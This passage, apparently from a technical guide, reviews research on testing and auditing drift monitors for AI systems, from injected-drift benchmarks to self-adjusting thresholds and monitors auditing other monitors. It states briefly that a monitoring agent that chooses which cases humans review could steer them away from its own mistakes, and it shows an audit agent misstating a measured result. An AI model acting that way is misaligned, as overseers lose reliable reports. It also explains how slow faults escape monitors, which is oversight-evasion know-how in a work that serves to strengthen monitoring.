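| Past changes | Reinstall a system prompt that caused trouble last spring | Faults the retailer has never had |

Artificial data make the test easy to control but may not resemble real traffic. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compromise by injecting drift into seven real datasets. They change how common each class is, swap class labels (which produces concept drift), or permute or filter the input features, and they make each change abruptly or gradually.

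Before injecting drift, researchers shuffle the messages to remove any drift already present. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns. A monitor that raises few false alarms on shuffled messages has therefore not been tested on seasonal changes, such as those around Christmas, and will probably raise more false alarms on live traffic.

### Scoring the alarms

Because the engineer knows when the drift began, she can sort every alarm. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count the first alarm within a set period after the change as a detection and any alarm outside that period as false. Further alarms within the period are repeats, which don't count against the monitor. They combine the results into one score:

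score = detection rate × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay)

Suppose the retailer injects ten changes, and its monitoring agent detects eight, raises two false alarms and takes an average of 250 messages out of a limit of 1,000. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. The three factors are worth reporting separately because a slow monitor and one that raises many false alarms can get the same score.

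Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Iovine and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as a share of alarms, while Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit of time. For gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues count the limit for detection from the start of the change, while Cerqueira and colleagues count it from the end. If a change takes 2,000 messages to complete and the limit is 1,000, an alarm 1,500 messages after the change starts is a detection under Cerqueira and colleagues' rule. Under Iovine and colleagues' rule, it is a false alarm and the change is a miss.

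Many drift detectors track a model's errors, and the choice of model can reverse their ranking. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that the detector DDM ranked first of three when paired with a simple statistical classifier and last when paired with a decision tree. Across 16 streams, detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, so a test with only abrupt changes overstates how well most monitors detect drift.

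A detector can also get a high detection rate by raising alarms constantly. *What Changed?* (2026) controls for this by adjusting each detector until it raises no false alarms on stable simulated data. Two detectors raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third avoided them only at a setting that missed every change on one kind of concept drift, and a fourth, once adjusted, missed 60% of those changes.

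### The hospital experiment

Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested their drift monitoring agents by altering the outputs of the model that predicts how breast tumours respond to chemotherapy. They used 235 reference cases and about 300 test cases from four sources, representing four hospitals. In each simulated series of predictions, they replaced a stretch with random numbers from a uniform distribution based on the mean and spread of the real predictions, scaled by the chosen strength of the drift.

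The simulations covered 27 settings, combining three drift strengths, three durations and three window sizes, and were repeated 500 times. They compared five ways to monitor the hospitals. In one, a central agent checked the pooled predictions. In the other four, each hospital had its own agent, and these four methods differed only in the reference they used.

| Monitoring scheme | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
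|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent, pooled reference | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.671 |
| Local agents, pooled reference | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| Local agents, each site's own reference | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.746 | 0.774 |
| Local agents, first live batch as reference | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 0.685 |
| Local agents, adaptive blend | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.743 |

Sensitivity is the share of drifting batches that trigger an alarm, and specificity is the share of normal batches that don't. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

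F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If precision is 0.9 and sensitivity 0.5, F1 is 0.64, lower than the ordinary average of 0.7, because F1 penalises a monitor that does well on only one of the two. (The table shows averages over many runs, so its F1 scores don't exactly match the formula.)

Making a monitor quicker to raise alarms usually increases sensitivity and reduces specificity, and the choice of reference had a similar effect here. The central agent rarely raised a false alarm but missed 45% of drifting batches, probably because a fault at one hospital is diluted in the pooled data. Local agents with the pooled reference missed only 10% but raised alarms on 35% of normal batches, since a hospital with unusual patients differs from the pool even when nothing has changed. Using each hospital's own past cases as the reference gave the best balance. The adaptive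 blend came second and is useful for a new hospital with no past cases.

False alarms were more frequent than expected. The agents used a threshold of 0.05, which should trigger alarms on about 5% of normal batches (a specificity of about 0.95) if the reference is a good match. Even with each site's own reference, the false alarm rate was nearly three times that. Two of the four sites had fewer than 15 reference cases, so their references may have been unrepresentative by chance.

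The F1 scores also depend on how common drift is. The injected drift lasted for 20% to 50% of each series. If only one batch in 100 drifted, local agents with their own references would catch about 86% of the drifting batches, but about 94% of their alarms would be false. Using the table's averages, their F1 would fall to about 0.11, slightly below the central agent's 0.13. A hospital where drift is rare could reasonably prefer the central agent, even though it has the lowest F1 in the table.

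Stronger and longer drifts were easier to detect, as expected. Larger windows made detection worse, although a larger sample should make a statistical test more sensitive. Rafael-Palou and colleagues suspect that this happened because the drift was abrupt. A large window is also more likely to mix normal and drifting predictions.

Replacing outputs with random numbers leaves out most of what happens when a real model fails. A new scanner might raise the predictions only for patients with dense breast tissue, and only by a few points, which would be a smaller and more selective change than the simulated one. A software bug might assign each prediction to the wrong patient. Every patient's result could then be wrong, but the distribution of predictions would be the same as before, so an agent that compares distributions couldn't detect the fault at any sample size.

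The simulation included no patients whose outcomes got worse, so it could not test whether an alarm indicated harm. Rafael-Palou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the causes of drift nor the loss of performance.

### Seventeen simulated agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated drift in the reasoning of a bank's AI agents. Their monitor tracks D, the distance between the average of an agent's recent reasoning and its Golden Path. A person reviews the agent's reasoning if D exceeds a threshold δ, and the agent goes offline if D exceeds 1.5δ.

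The simulation had 17 agents but no language model. Each piece of an agent's "reasoning" was a random vector of 128 numbers, scattered around a direction assigned to that agent. The researchers made one top-tier agent fail its tests and injected drift into it and the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly. The monitor took all seven offline and flagged none of the ten healthy ones.

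This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The drifted agents had distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the injected change was large, and the simulation doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a change a quarter of that size. The absence of false alarms is unsurprising because the thresholds allow false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 10% for the three tiers, and at those rates ten independent healthy agents would all pass about 55% of the time. The reported results also come from only one random seed.

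The more useful result concerns the threshold, which an engineer can set only by knowing how large D gets when nothing has changed. A common method is to split the approved samples in half and measure the distance between the halves, which for top-tier agents have 250 samples each. But in use, the monitor compares 500 approved samples with only 100 live ones, and an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250.

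With n samples on one side and m on the other, the typical distance between two healthy averages is proportional to 1/n + 1/m.

| Agent tier | Approved samples | Live samples | Noise in use | Noise with half-split | Half-split threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Too low |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.020 | Too high |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.080 | Far too high |

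For Tier 1, D in use is typically 50% larger than the half-split suggests. With 128 dimensions, random differences largely average out, so D stays close to its typical value. If the noise is equal in every direction, the 5% threshold is only about 20% above the half-split average, and most healthy agents exceed it. This agrees with Narayanan and Nagaraj's finding that the half-split method falsely flagged healthy top-tier agents roughly 90% of the time. (The 90% is an error rate. The simulation itself had only three healthy agents in that tier.)

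In Tier 3, the same mistake hides drift. One drifted agent's half-split threshold was 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so the agent got only a review when it should have gone offline.

Matched calibration removes the problem by copying the real comparison. The engineer draws 500 samples at random from the approved set, with replacement, and averages them. She then draws and averages another 100 in the same way, measures D between the two averages, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that D exceeds in 5% of the repetitions. With this method, all three healthy top-tier agents fell below their thresholds, at 0.70 to 0.83 of the threshold value.

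Any monitor that compares samples of different sizes can have this fault, including the retailer's. Matched calibration still assumes that live samples vary the way the approved ones do. If many of this week's conversations are about one delayed shipment, they will resemble one another more than the approved samples do, and false alarms will rise again.

### Simulated shifts and real hospitals

An AI agent can also choose which changes to simulate. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built one called ModelAuditor to test medical image classifiers before doctors use them. It works as follows:

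1. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asks the user about the task, the equipment and the patients.
2. Two copies of the language model debate which measures of performance matter and which of 22 image changes are realistic, such as blur, compression or different lighting.
3. Ordinary code applies the chosen changes to a sample of images and measures how much the classifier's performance falls.
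4. The agent writes a report and recommends changes to the training data.

An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 cents. In one example, the user wanted to run a prize-winning melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. A modest change in brightness reduced the share of melanomas it caught from 59% to 47%. According to the agent's report, the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but at 47% it would miss more than half. Ordinary code produced the measurement, and the language model apparently misinterpreted it.

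On real photographs from other sources, the classifier's AUC fell by over 15%. Kuhn and Buettner take this as confirmation of the audit. But those photographs differed from the training images in lighting, framing and background at once, so the fall can't show which of the predicted weaknesses contributed to it.

They also ran a better test of whether the simulated changes resemble real ones. They retrained four classifiers on images altered as ModelAuditor recommended, then tested them on images from hospitals or clinics that had supplied no training data. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on unaltered images and on images altered with AutoAugment, a generic set of alterations. The table shows the paper's results, averaged over the four classifiers.

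| Real change | Measure | Unaltered | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Balanced accuracy | 86.1 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | AUC × 100 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Skin images from Australia instead of Vienna | AUC × 100 | 78.5 | 73.0 | 80.9 |

Training on simulated changes helped with real ones, beating training on unaltered images in all 12 comparisons. On slides and X-rays, much of the benefit came from altering the images at all, since AutoAugment did nearly as well. On skin images, AutoAugment did harm on average, and the agent's tailored choice of alterations mattered much more. Kuhn and Buettner report that the agent chose the same performance measures as independent experts, but they didn't compare its recommended alterations with an expert's, which might have worked equally well.

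The experiment also measured whether the recommendations improve a classifier, not whether an audit predicts how badly the classifier will fail. The chest X-ray datasets differ, for example, in how common each disease is, which blurring images can't simulate. Kuhn and Buettner accept that even a large catalogue of simulated shifts can never be exhaustive, and recommend continuous monitoring after launch.

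### How often a simulated pass holds up

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured how often success in a simulator survives in a real building. They studied software that controls a smart home, so their results say nothing directly about drift monitors, but the method could work for those too. They ran the same commands in a simulator and on real lights, and calculated the false clearance risk:

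FCR = Pr(fails in reality | passes in the simulator)

The researchers used a camera as an independent check, after testing whether it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. If it couldn't, they didn't count the trial as agreement.

All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures, an FCR of 17.5%. In each failure, the test checked the light a fraction of a second after the command, before the light had responded. All 240 trials passed once the lights had time to settle, so the accuracy of the simulated result depended on when the lights were checked.

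The retailer could have a similar problem with refunds. A simulated refund tool may report success at once, while a real bank takes two days and sometimes rejects the payment. A monitoring agent that passed its tests in the simulation might mark every refund as complete too soon.

A second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with the first on every case that both could judge, even though the camera had recorded failures in some of those cases. Simulators can share the same simplifications, so their agreement is weak evidence. Real measurements were more useful. Zhan and colleagues used earlier physical tests to estimate which simulated passes would fail, and their estimates beat a simple baseline in all 11 later sessions. However, a plain lookup table of each device's past delays did better than their method in seven of the last eight sessions.

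The results also vary by site. At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the software's reported states or in the settled results, partly because some devices there reported a change only after carrying it out. A retailer would therefore have to measure its own false clearance risk, for example by injecting a few harmless changes into a small share of live traffic and comparing the alarms with those in the simulation.

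### A simulation cited as observation

Some simulations don't test a monitor against anything real. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%, as AI agents drifted over long series of interactions. Writers on AI agents often cite these figures, which come from 847 simulated workflows in finance, compliance and office automation.

Rath reports modelling the agents with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, using simulation parameters to set the correct answers, and calls the fall in success "projected". The paper doesn't explain how the models' characteristics were turned into numbers, and the data are available only on request. The size of the fall may therefore mostly reflect Rath's assumptions about how agents decline. The paper also compares workflows that scored badly on a stability index with workflows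 that scored well, so the result doesn't show how far a typical agent's success rate would fall.

The paper blurs the distinction by referring to "our data" in its discussion and listing 18-month "observation windows" among its limitations, as if someone had watched real agents for that long. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) cites the 847 workflows and the 42% fall under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". It does say that Rath simulated the workflows, but uses the result to support a claim that real agents break down within hundreds of operations.

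Agents may well get worse over long sessions, and the paper's index, which combines measures such as tool use and reply length, could be worth trying on real logs. But the retailer can't use the 42% figure to predict how quickly its assistant will decline or to decide how often to test it. To find out, it would have to run the assistant through several hundred real or realistic interactions and score the results.

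### Changes that nobody injected

Passing a simulated test shows that a monitor can detect changes of the kind and size that the engineer injected. If the retailer alters 10% of refund answers in each of 20 independent trials and its agent raises an alarm every time, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent detects at least 86% of such changes. The trials do not show whether the agent would detect a fault that alters 2% of refund answers, or one that leaves the answers alone but makes the assistant search other customers' orders.

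Testing several sizes of change is fairly easy. An engineer can reduce the injected change step by step until the agent starts to miss it, then report that limit along with the false-alarm rate. Covering more kinds of change is harder, because somebody has to think of them first. For example, nobody had simulated the drift caused by the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour.

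A partial remedy is to test the monitoring agent on changes kept secret from whoever tunes it. Cerqueira and colleagues tune each detector on all but one dataset and test it on the remaining one, to avoid settings that suit only familiar data. An engineer could do the same with kinds of drift, for example by tuning the agent on altered answers and changed traffic, then testing it on a damaged document index. If the agent misses the damaged index, it will probably miss other unfamiliar faults too. Detecting the damage would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the agent can detect faults nobody has thought of.

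## How the monitor itself is audited

A monitoring agent that passes its tests in January can fail in June, because its own parts go out of date.

| Part | How it goes stale | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | It describes an old version of the assistant, or it has absorbed a fault | Compare it with an older reference that nobody has altered |
| Threshold | Traffic becomes noisier or quieter, so the false-alarm rate changes | Measure the null rate again |
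| Probe set | Customers ask new questions, the returns policy changes, or a developer trains the model on the probes | Compare it with recent messages and the current policy |
| Judge model | The provider updates it, or the assistant adopts a style that it misjudges | Rescore transcripts that people have already scored |

These faults rarely cause an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for any failure during which every measurement in use looks normal. Sometimes the available data could reveal the failure, but nobody has set up the right check. In one composite example, an assistant's replies grew longer, but the team had no alert for length and found out three weeks later from support tickets. In other cases, no check on the available data would reveal the failure, so the company needs a new kind of evidence.

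Bajaj treats broken measurement as a separate class, which includes scores that no longer track quality, leaked test questions, tests that don't resemble real traffic, and averages that hide a change in the spread of results. These categories make a useful checklist, but the numbers attached to them are weak. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. The collection can't include silent failures that nobody discovered. The paper is also inconsistent, because its abstract describes operational failures as always silent by definition, while the main text applies that description to evaluation failures.

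### Thresholds that adjust themselves

One remedy for a stale threshold is to let the monitoring agent adjust it automatically. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, a single-author preprint, works out what this costs. Suppose the agent gives each of the assistant's replies a score for how unusual it is, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold q. After each reply, it updates the threshold:

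q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

Here e_t is 1 if reply t caused an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target alarm rate, and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each reply that causes an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095, and each reply that doesn't lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one reply in 20 causes an alarm, so the alarm rate settles at 5%.

Now suppose an update permanently raises every score by 0.5. Alarms become more frequent, and they push the threshold up until it is 0.5 higher than it would otherwise have been. An alarm in place of a quiet reply moves the threshold by 0.01, so the climb takes

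0.5 / 0.01 = 50 extra alarms

in total. The alarm rate then returns to 5%, although the fault is still there. If staff dismiss those 50 alarms as a bad afternoon, they won't get any more.

A gradual fault is even easier to miss. If the scores rise by 0.0001 per reply, the threshold has to rise at the same pace, which requires an extra alarm rate of 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. The agent then raises alarms on 6% of replies instead of 5%. After 100,000 replies, the scores have risen by 10, or 20 times the sudden jump, and the alarm rate is still about 6%. The threshold can't rise faster than 0.0095 per reply, so if the scores keep rising faster than that, every reply eventually causes an alarm.

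Both results follow from adding up the updates. Over any period,

extra alarms = (threshold at the end − threshold at the start) / η

An alarm rate of 5% therefore doesn't show that the assistant is healthy. The retailer can recover some of the lost information by plotting the threshold, because a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 still shows the jump long after the alarms have stopped.

Atarmla confirmed the formulas in simulations with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. A jump of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a ramp that reached eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

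The alarm rate is also steadier than the usual formula for random events predicts, because each alarm makes the next one slightly less likely. Its standard deviation over L replies shrinks in proportion to 1/L instead of 1/√L. With η = 0.01, α = 0.05 and normally distributed noise, the standard deviation over 10,000 replies is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.22 under the usual formula. A rise from 5% to 6% is therefore stronger evidence of drift than the usual formula suggests. In one simulation, Atarmla tested both formulas on drifts that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points. Tests using the correct formula detected every drift, tests using the usual one detected none, and neither produced false alarms.

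Changing η doesn't remove the problem. At η = 0.001, the jump of 0.5 would cause 500 extra alarms, which staff would probably notice, but a harmless jump of the same size would cause just as many. At η = 0.1, the jump would cause only five extra alarms.

### The blind set

The self-adjusting threshold is one way to tolerate harmless drift. Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every method.

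Suppose the retailer's refund rate changes with the seasons, so the monitoring agent has to tolerate a drift of up to 0.1 percentage points a week in either direction. A fault then makes wrongful refunds rise by 0.2 points a week, just as legitimate refunds begin to fall by 0.1 points a week. The total rises by 0.1 points a week, which the agent accepts as normal. After 20 weeks, the fault accounts for four percentage points of the refund rate.

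To put this in general terms, write each observation as y = μ + θ + ξ, where μ is harmless drift, θ is the fault and ξ is random noise. Suppose the fault is the difference between two drifts that the agent must tolerate, so θ = μ′ − μ″. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the harmless drift is μ″, the agent observes μ″ + θ + ξ = μ′ + ξ, exactly what it would observe from a healthy assistant with drift μ′.
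2. The agent may raise a false alarm on that healthy assistant with probability at most α, so it detects the fault with probability at most α.

The blind set consists of all differences between two drifts that the agent must tolerate. If the agent must tolerate every drift that changes by at most v per step, the blind set contains every fault θ that changes by at most 2v per step, however large θ eventually becomes. This is because θ = θ/2 − (−θ/2), and θ/2 and −θ/2 each change by at most v per step.

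This is a worst-case result. A fault slower than v is invisible even without harmless drift. A fault between v and 2v is hidden only if harmless drift offsets enough of it, as in the refund example. If that rarely happens, a good monitor may still catch most faults in this range.

The proof assumes that:

- drift and fault add together, and both start from zero
- the noise behaves the same way with and without the fault
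- the agent sees only these observations
- the agent must respect its false-alarm limit for every tolerated drift, however unlikely.

The limit applies however the agent makes its decisions, so a better statistic can't avoid it. Staff can get around it with other evidence, for example by checking 100 refunds against the policy.

A company with a self-adjusting threshold may choose v without realising it. With η = 0.01, staff who ignore any alarm rate up to 6% tolerate a drift of 0.0001 per reply. If the company then treats all of this drift as normal, faults of up to 0.0002 per reply can go undetected. It would do better to set v from what it knows about its seasonal changes. Comparing against a fixed reference would reveal the slow ramp, but it would also flag every harmless change that accumulates.

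### When the judge changes too

If the provider updates the judge model in the same month as the assistant and the assistant's score falls, either the assistant has got worse or the judge has become stricter. The retailer can rule out the second explanation by keeping the old judge, but only while the provider still offers it.

Otherwise, the retailer needs a frozen set of transcripts that people have scored. Because the transcripts stay the same, the judge must have changed if the new version rejects more of them than the old one did by more than its null rate. The human scores show whether its judgements have improved. In this invented example, the frozen set contains 100 wrong replies and 300 right ones.

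| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies it rejects | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right replies it rejects | 15 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Share of live replies it rejects | 12.5% | 18% |

Let c be the share of wrong replies that the judge rejects, f the share of right replies that it rejects, and r the share of live replies that it rejects. Then

error rate = (r − f) / (c − f)

With the old judge, the assistant's error rate was (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. With the new judge, it is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. The error rate hasn't changed, so the whole rise in rejections came from the judge. A retailer that applied the old judge's c and f to the new judge's results would get 17% and might roll back a harmless update.

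This method assumes that the judge scores new replies the same way it scores the frozen ones. An update could break that assumption by making the assistant write longer, more confident replies that the judge overrates. The frozen set contains no such replies, so people also have to score a fresh sample from the new version.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, builds this into the decision to accept an update. The framework is for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory, and it starts from an identity:

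change in the judge's score = change under a reference procedure + discrepancy

The reference procedure might be human review or a check by ordinary code. For each proposed update, the company measures the discrepancy on a fresh sample and calculates a cautious upper limit for it. It subtracts that limit from a cautious estimate of the improvement and accepts the update only if enough improvement remains.

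Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation without real agents. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be helpful or harmful. When the judge overrated updates by 0.25 on Lonkar's scale, the uncalibrated gate, which trusted the judge, accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, and the calibrated gate did so in none. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the uncalibrated gate probably failed almost every time it could. These results depend largely on the numbers chosen for the simulation. Harmful updates had a true effect of −0.10, so the judge scored them at +0.15, well above the pass mark of 0.05. With a bias of 0.10, neither gate accepted any harmful updates.

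The calibrated gate needs many human reviews. With 5,000 calibration cases per update and measure, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful updates, depending on the bias. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. Reviewing 5,000 cases at two minutes each would take 167 hours. However, the simulation used the noisiest discrepancies possible. A judge that usually agrees with people should need far fewer cases if the company uses a less cautious formula.

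Lonkar also covers replacing the baseline that the company compares updates against. A "bridge test" compares the new baseline with the old one on fresh samples, and the losses permitted at each replacement add up. If each of five replacements may lose one point, and the current version may be two points below the latest baseline, the company has allowed a total loss of seven points. Recording the total makes a slow decline much harder to overlook.

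### The Qualixar rule

A company could also suspend a judge automatically when its scores change too much. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes software for running teams of AI agents that does this. It compares the distribution of a judge's recent scores, P, with an earlier distribution, R, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(R‖M), where M = (P + R)/2

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a judge's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) exceeds 0.877, the software suspends that judge from voting. If at least half the judges drift at once, it resets their references using a separate "golden" evaluation set.

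The JSD is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap. That maximum depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't give.

| Logarithm | Maximum JSD | What a threshold of 0.877 does |
|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | 1 | Suspends a judge only after an almost complete change |
| Natural | 0.693 | Never suspends a judge |
| Base 10 | 0.301 | Never suspends a judge |

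Even in base 2, the threshold is very high. A judge that used to approve 98% of replies and now approves 2% has a JSD of 0.86, so it would keep its vote. A judge whose approvals fall from 90% to 50% scores only 0.15. On any rating scale, the old and new distributions must overlap by less than about 12% before the rule takes effect. An unchanged judge that gives 100 scores on a five-point scale in each period would typically have a JSD of about 0.014.

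Bhardwaj attributes the threshold to an earlier paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), and says it was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions. But *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the threshold's symbol, Θ, for a reliability index, a weighted average of measures such as compliance and stability, where higher is better. The threshold may be odd because 0.877 was originally a value of that index. The second paper also gives the JSD a range of 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms.

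The rule could also suspend an accurate judge, because the judge's scores will fall if the agents' work really does get worse. A lower threshold wouldn't fix this. The company should instead apply the rule to scores on a frozen set of transcripts, where only the judge can change. It could then set the threshold from repeated runs of an unchanged judge. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a bad initial reference could hide drift, and the paper's evaluation doesn't cover the drift rule.

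### A loop that repairs the monitor

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a more complete way to maintain a monitor. They used safety classifiers, which decide whether an exchange with a language model is safe or unsafe, and added two small statistical models, called probes, to each one. The probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict that is probably wrong and raises an alarm if likely errors become more common.

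The probes can go stale as well, so an alarm starts a maintenance loop:

1. The system records the mix of traffic at the time of the alarm.
2. It obtains 300 fresh labels on exchanges with that mix.
3. It uses them to train and calibrate a candidate repair.
4. It tests the candidate on 300 other labelled exchanges. The candidate passes if it catches nearly as much unsafe content as the system did before the drift, and blocks hardly any more safe content. The tolerance is five percentage points on each.
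5. If the candidate fails, the system obtains more labels and tries again, up to four attempts in all. After that it escalates, and the company fine-tunes the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by gradually adding a category of harmful content that was absent from the probes' training data. They ran the loop on one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, ten times for each of ten categories. The loop repaired the probes in 79 of the 100 runs, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the final test. Without the cap on labels, the loop repaired the probes in 87 runs, and the other 13 still failed when the data ran out.

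Some of those repairs may have changed little. The repaired probe caught more unsafe content than the old one in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 percentage points. The test is also imprecise, with a standard error of three to seven points on the share of unsafe content caught. If the standard error is five, a candidate that is really eight points worse than before the drift would still meet that tolerance about 27% of the time.

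In a separate detection trial, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs where new content was added, typically when that content had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores detected the change in all 100 runs and raised no false alarms in the 90 unchanged ones, though it detected the change slightly later, at 13.4%. Any alarm can start the loop, so a company could reasonably use this simpler test.

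The most worrying result came from running several campaigns in succession. After each accepted repair, the system added the new harmful content to its reference and recalibrated the monitor. Five such chains achieved 12 repairs in total. Three chains ended in escalation, but in the other two the next harmful category caused no alarm. By the end of the longest chain, more than half the reference was attack material. The monitor had come to treat attacks as normal, much as a self-adjusting threshold would. Without an alarm, the system ran no audit and so had no labels to show whether the new content was getting through.

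The labels have a weakness too, because they came from GPT-5-Nano applying a written policy, and a monitor corrected with them learns GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. GPT-5-Nano agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other. Sandoval and Topcu later compared the corrected verdicts with the human labels, across three classifiers and two datasets. In two of the six combinations, the corrections reduced agreement with the human labels, because the original classifier had matched them more often than GPT-5-Nano did.

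A company that rents a closed model can't add probes, because it has no access to the model's internal state. But it could use the same steps to repair its own separate monitor.

### Who audits the auditor

Independent labels are the most direct check. The retailer can have staff score randomly chosen conversations, including ones that caused no alarm, before seeing the monitoring agent's verdict. If staff find no serious faults in 300 conversations without alarms, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations contain one. At 10,000 such conversations a week, nearly 100 could still contain a serious fault.

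Seeded faults help test the agent because real ones are rare. The retailer could mix 50 transcripts with known faults into a week's traffic and count how many the agent catches. If it catches 45, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The same transcripts can test the human reviewers, who may have begun to approve everything by reflex. As with simulated drift, the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant.

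A second model can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in 18,000 trials in which one AI agent handed its work to another and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules. When both agents ran on the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

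If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1% of cases. With a 90% overlap, both will fail on about 9.5%, so the second model adds almost nothing. The experiment tested agents that worked in sequence, and the overlap may differ for judges that look for errors. The overlap is still a good reason not to let a model grade itself. Anthropic used five models as judges in its first Petri trial for a similar reason.

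Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the retailer can have two people score some of the same transcripts separately and record how often they disagree. If they disagree on 8% of cases, the retailer can't use their labels to establish that a judge is 97% accurate. Frequent disagreement may also mean that the policy is unclear, and adding reviewers won't fix that.

This raises the question of who checks the reviewers, and who checks those people. Adding more models doesn't end the regress if they all read the same logs. The blind-set proof covers any decision rule, so a committee of ten monitors has the same blind set as one monitor if it uses the same scores and must tolerate the same drift.

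In practice, the regress ends with evidence from outside the loop, such as the bank's record of a refund, the warehouse's scan of a returned parcel or the published returns policy. This evidence can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than the monitor, so an error would escape notice only if it affected both in matching ways. Bajaj gives an example from TRL, an open-source library for training language models. A bug made one calculation wrong while every training measurement looked healthy, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

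Outside evidence helps only if the monitoring agent can't change or select it. An agent that chooses which conversations people review could unintentionally steer them away from its own mistakes by sending them the cases it finds suspicious. The retailer should keep the random sampling, the planted faults and the frozen transcripts outside the agent's control. It also needs fresh cases for each new version of the monitor, because a good score on cases that engineers have already used to improve it is not independent evidence.
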